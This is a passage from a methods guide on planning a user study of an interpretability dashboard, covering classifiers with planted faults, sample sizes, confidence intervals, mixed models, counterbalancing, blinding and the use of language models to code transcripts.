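| Professor, Portland then Denver | Nurse | Professor |
| Professor, Denver then Portland | Nurse | Nurse |
| Nurse, Portland then Denver | Professor | Professor |

If the experimenters had used only the last two kinds, she would have scored full marks with a false account. They should identify several plausible wrong rules during a pilot and pick new cases where those rules give different answers.

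One sheet is too short to measure a person's ability. Lincroft and colleagues estimated that one person's score on the 13-question PatchLens quiz had a standard error of about one and a half questions. The verdicts become informative when the experimenters add them up over many participants.

After the last prediction in each dashboard audit, recruiters also mark the features that a classifier of nurses and professors shouldn't use, because they can judge whether a feature belongs in a hiring decision. The experimenters turn those features off and measure accuracy on biographies where the planted rule gives the wrong answer. For comparison, they separately turn off the same number of features chosen at random and the same number chosen with knowledge of the rule. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turning off the features that the researchers judged irrelevant did as well on average accuracy as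 turning off features chosen with labelled data that revealed gender. Using recruiters who don't know the fault would make the test stricter.

### How many people to watch for problems with the dashboard

The number of participants depends on what the experimenters want to learn. The think-aloud recordings serve partly to uncover problems, such as mistaking the bar for an effect. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

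1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each participant independently has probability p of encountering a given problem with the dashboard, the chance that at least one of n participants encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.31 and five participants, this chance is 84%. With p = 0.1 and eight participants, it is 57%, and reaching 90% would take 22 participants.

The figure of 0.31 comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) and is an average over 11 studies of ordinary software. The values varied widely and were as low as 0.12 for a suite of office programs. Fifteen people tested that suite and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which only one person encountered, so there were probably many more to find.

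Problems also differ in how many users they affect. If one affects half of all users and another affects 12%, the average is 31%, but five participants have a 97% chance of revealing the first and a 47% chance of revealing the second. Those chances average 72%, lower than the 84% predicted from the average rate. Results also depend on which users happen to be recruited. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) reports a test with 60 users, in which some random sets of five found 99% of the known problems and others found 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%.

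Five people would be enough for a pilot meant to fix the most common problems before the main study. The formula gives the chance that a problem will come up, but the experimenter still has to recognise it. A participant who mistakes a bar for an effect may show no sign of confusion.

### How precise a count of eight people is

A study may also report how many participants did something, such as the seven of eight who recognised the first fault in the SemanticLens sessions run by Labarta and colleagues. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count:

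[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 out of 8 people, the interval runs from about 53% to 98%, so the true rate among similar people could be barely more than half.

The textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would run from 65% to 110%. For 8 out of 8 it would have zero width, implying no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 68% to 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

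Each of the 16 researchers audits one clean network with the dashboard. If none of them reports a fault, the same calculation still gives an interval of 0% to 19% for the false alarm rate.

### How many people to compare the tools

Suppose that people predict 60% of labels correctly with the plain page, and the experimenters want a good chance of detecting an improvement to 75%. If each person used one tool and answered one question, the number needed in each group would be

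n = 7.85 × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25] / 0.15² ≈ 150

The 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Almost no study could recruit two groups of 150 interpretability researchers. A study that records only whether each person found the fault would need the same number, so uplift in the success rate can't be the main outcome here.

Asking each person more questions makes the score less noisy. In this study, each participant makes 16 predictions with each tool, eight per network. Suppose people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Having everyone use both tools reduces the noise further, because these differences in skill then cancel out. People may still benefit by different amounts, so for the last row of the table, suppose the benefit also has a standard deviation of 10 points.

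| Design | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| Two groups, one prediction each | 300 |
| Two groups, 16 predictions each | 34 |
| One group, 16 predictions with each tool | 15 |

The savings depend on those assumed standard deviations, which a pilot should check. Adding questions reduces the number of people needed only up to a point. Because people differ, two groups would need at least seven people each even with perfectly measured scores, before any correction for small samples.

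Sixteen researchers and 16 recruiters would therefore be just enough to detect a 15-point benefit within each group. The study could reliably detect a difference between the two groups' benefits only if that difference were about 19 points or more.

### Analysing repeated answers

Sixteen researchers give 512 predictions in step 3, but these aren't 512 independent results. One careless participant affects 32 of them, and one confusing biography affects everybody who reads it. A mixed model accounts for this by including both people and biographies as sources of variation:

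log-odds of a correct prediction = a + b × dashboard + c × second day + person + (person's extra benefit) × dashboard + biography

"Dashboard" is 1 for predictions made with the dashboard and 0 otherwise, and "second day" is coded the same way. The model estimates b, the average benefit of the dashboard, while allowing some people to be better than others, some to gain more from the dashboard, and some biographies to be harder. Lincroft and colleagues used a similar model for the PatchLens quiz, but without the terms for the day and each person's extra benefit, because each participant used one tool in one session.

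A mixed model can't make up for having only two planted faults. If the dashboard happens to suit the city fault, hundreds of predictions about that network will make the estimate look precise without showing that it holds for a third fault. When experts are scarce, adding faults may be more useful than adding questions about the same ones.

### Order effects

People get better with practice, so the experimenters vary which tool comes first and which set of networks it is used on. Set A contains the network with the city fault and the clean twin of the weekday network. Set B contains the other two.

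| Participants of each kind | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Dashboard, set A | Plain page, set B |
| 4 | Dashboard, set B | Plain page, set A |
| 4 | Plain page, set A | Dashboard, set B |
| 4 | Plain page, set B | Dashboard, set A |

The researchers assign people to rows at random. Within each row, two people start with the faulty network and two with the clean one. Every network appears equally often with each tool and on each day, so neither practice nor an easy network can give the dashboard an advantage.

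This arrangement doesn't remove carry-over that is stronger in one order than in the other. Someone who learns from the dashboard that single words can drive the label may spend the second day testing single words on the plain page, making that page look better than it is. The experimenters can check for this by comparing the tools on the first day alone, but that discards half the data and leaves a comparison of two small groups.

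### Scorers, friends and preregistration

One person first removes phrases from the written accounts that would reveal the tool, such as "the feature page showed". Two other people then score the accounts without knowing which tool the participant used, whether she was a researcher or a recruiter, or what anyone else wrote. They need to know the planted rule. For the city fault, an account gets two points if it names both cities and their order, one if it names only one city or both without the order, and none otherwise. The scorers report their agreement before they discuss anything.

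Interpretability is a small field, so some participants will know the people who built the dashboard. These participants may want it to do well or may have already heard how it works. The experimenters exclude the builders' current colleagues and co-authors, ask everyone else about their connections to the builders, and repeat the analysis without anyone who reports one. They present the dashboard and the plain page as two prototypes without naming the makers. This blinding is imperfect because participants can see which prototype took more work. Favoritism can inflate ratings more easily than accuracy at predicting labels, although a friend of the builders might try harder with the dashboard.

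The moderator shouldn't have built the dashboard or know which networks are faulty. In the workshop before PatchLens, some participants based their trust in a technique on conversations with the organisers. A script should therefore specify which questions the moderator may answer and how.

Before the first session, the experimenters publish a preregistration, a dated plan that they can't quietly change later. It fixes the claim, the main outcome, the number of participants, the model above, the scoring rules and the reasons for excluding anyone. Exclusions need particular care because, in the PatchLens experiment, bringing back six excluded people more than halved the gap between the tools. The experimenters can still explore the recordings for unexpected patterns, as long as they report these separately.

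### Language models as coders

Sixty-four recorded sessions would take people weeks to code, so a language model could do much of the work. The experimenters give it the codebook and the transcripts, with the tools' names removed, but not the claim that the study is testing. Two people independently code a random fifth of the passages without seeing the model's answers. If the model agrees with each of them about as well as they agree with each other, the experimenters can use its codes for the rest. They should check this separately for each important code and each tool, because average agreement could be good even if the model repeatedly codes doubt about the plain page as doubt about the classifier.

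Labarta and colleagues instead used a language model to suggest codes, which they then checked. People still decide the final codes this way, but starting from a list of suggestions may keep them from thinking of what is missing. It is safer for people to draft the codebook from the pilot transcripts first, then use the model to look for codes they missed.

The model that codes the transcripts also shouldn't be the one that wrote the labels on the feature pages. If it wrongly labeled a feature "Denver", it may mark a participant correct for repeating the mistake. The consent form also has to mention the language model, since participants' recorded remarks may otherwise go to a company they never agreed to share them with.

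### Which conclusions the results could support

Suppose the researchers predict 14 points better with the dashboard, with an interval from 4 to 24. The experimenters could then say that the dashboard improved researchers' predictions about these four classifiers. They could use the scoring sheets to see whether the remaining errors came mostly from misreading, from disbelief or from the dashboard itself, and so decide whether to rewrite the tutorial or retrain the SAE. If the measured average benefit were zero instead, the interval would run from about −10 to +10 points. That would rule out the 15-point benefit the experimenters had hoped for, but not a smaller one that might still be useful.

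Neither result would show how well the dashboard works on faults that arise naturally. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether uplift measured on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. A biography classifier is also much simpler than a language model that generates text, so researchers would have to repeat the study on such a model.

Testing whether the dashboard leads to better research would take months of use. Several teams could use it on their own networks, with a randomly chosen half starting three months after the others. Every team would keep a dated log of its claims about features, with a prediction for each, and outsiders would later test a random sample of the claims by intervening on the network. The experimenters could then compare the share of claims that hold up in teams with and without the dashboard. They would also see how users' habits change. After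 a few weeks, a researcher may have learned to distrust labels like "Denver", or she may have stopped checking labels because most turned out to be right.
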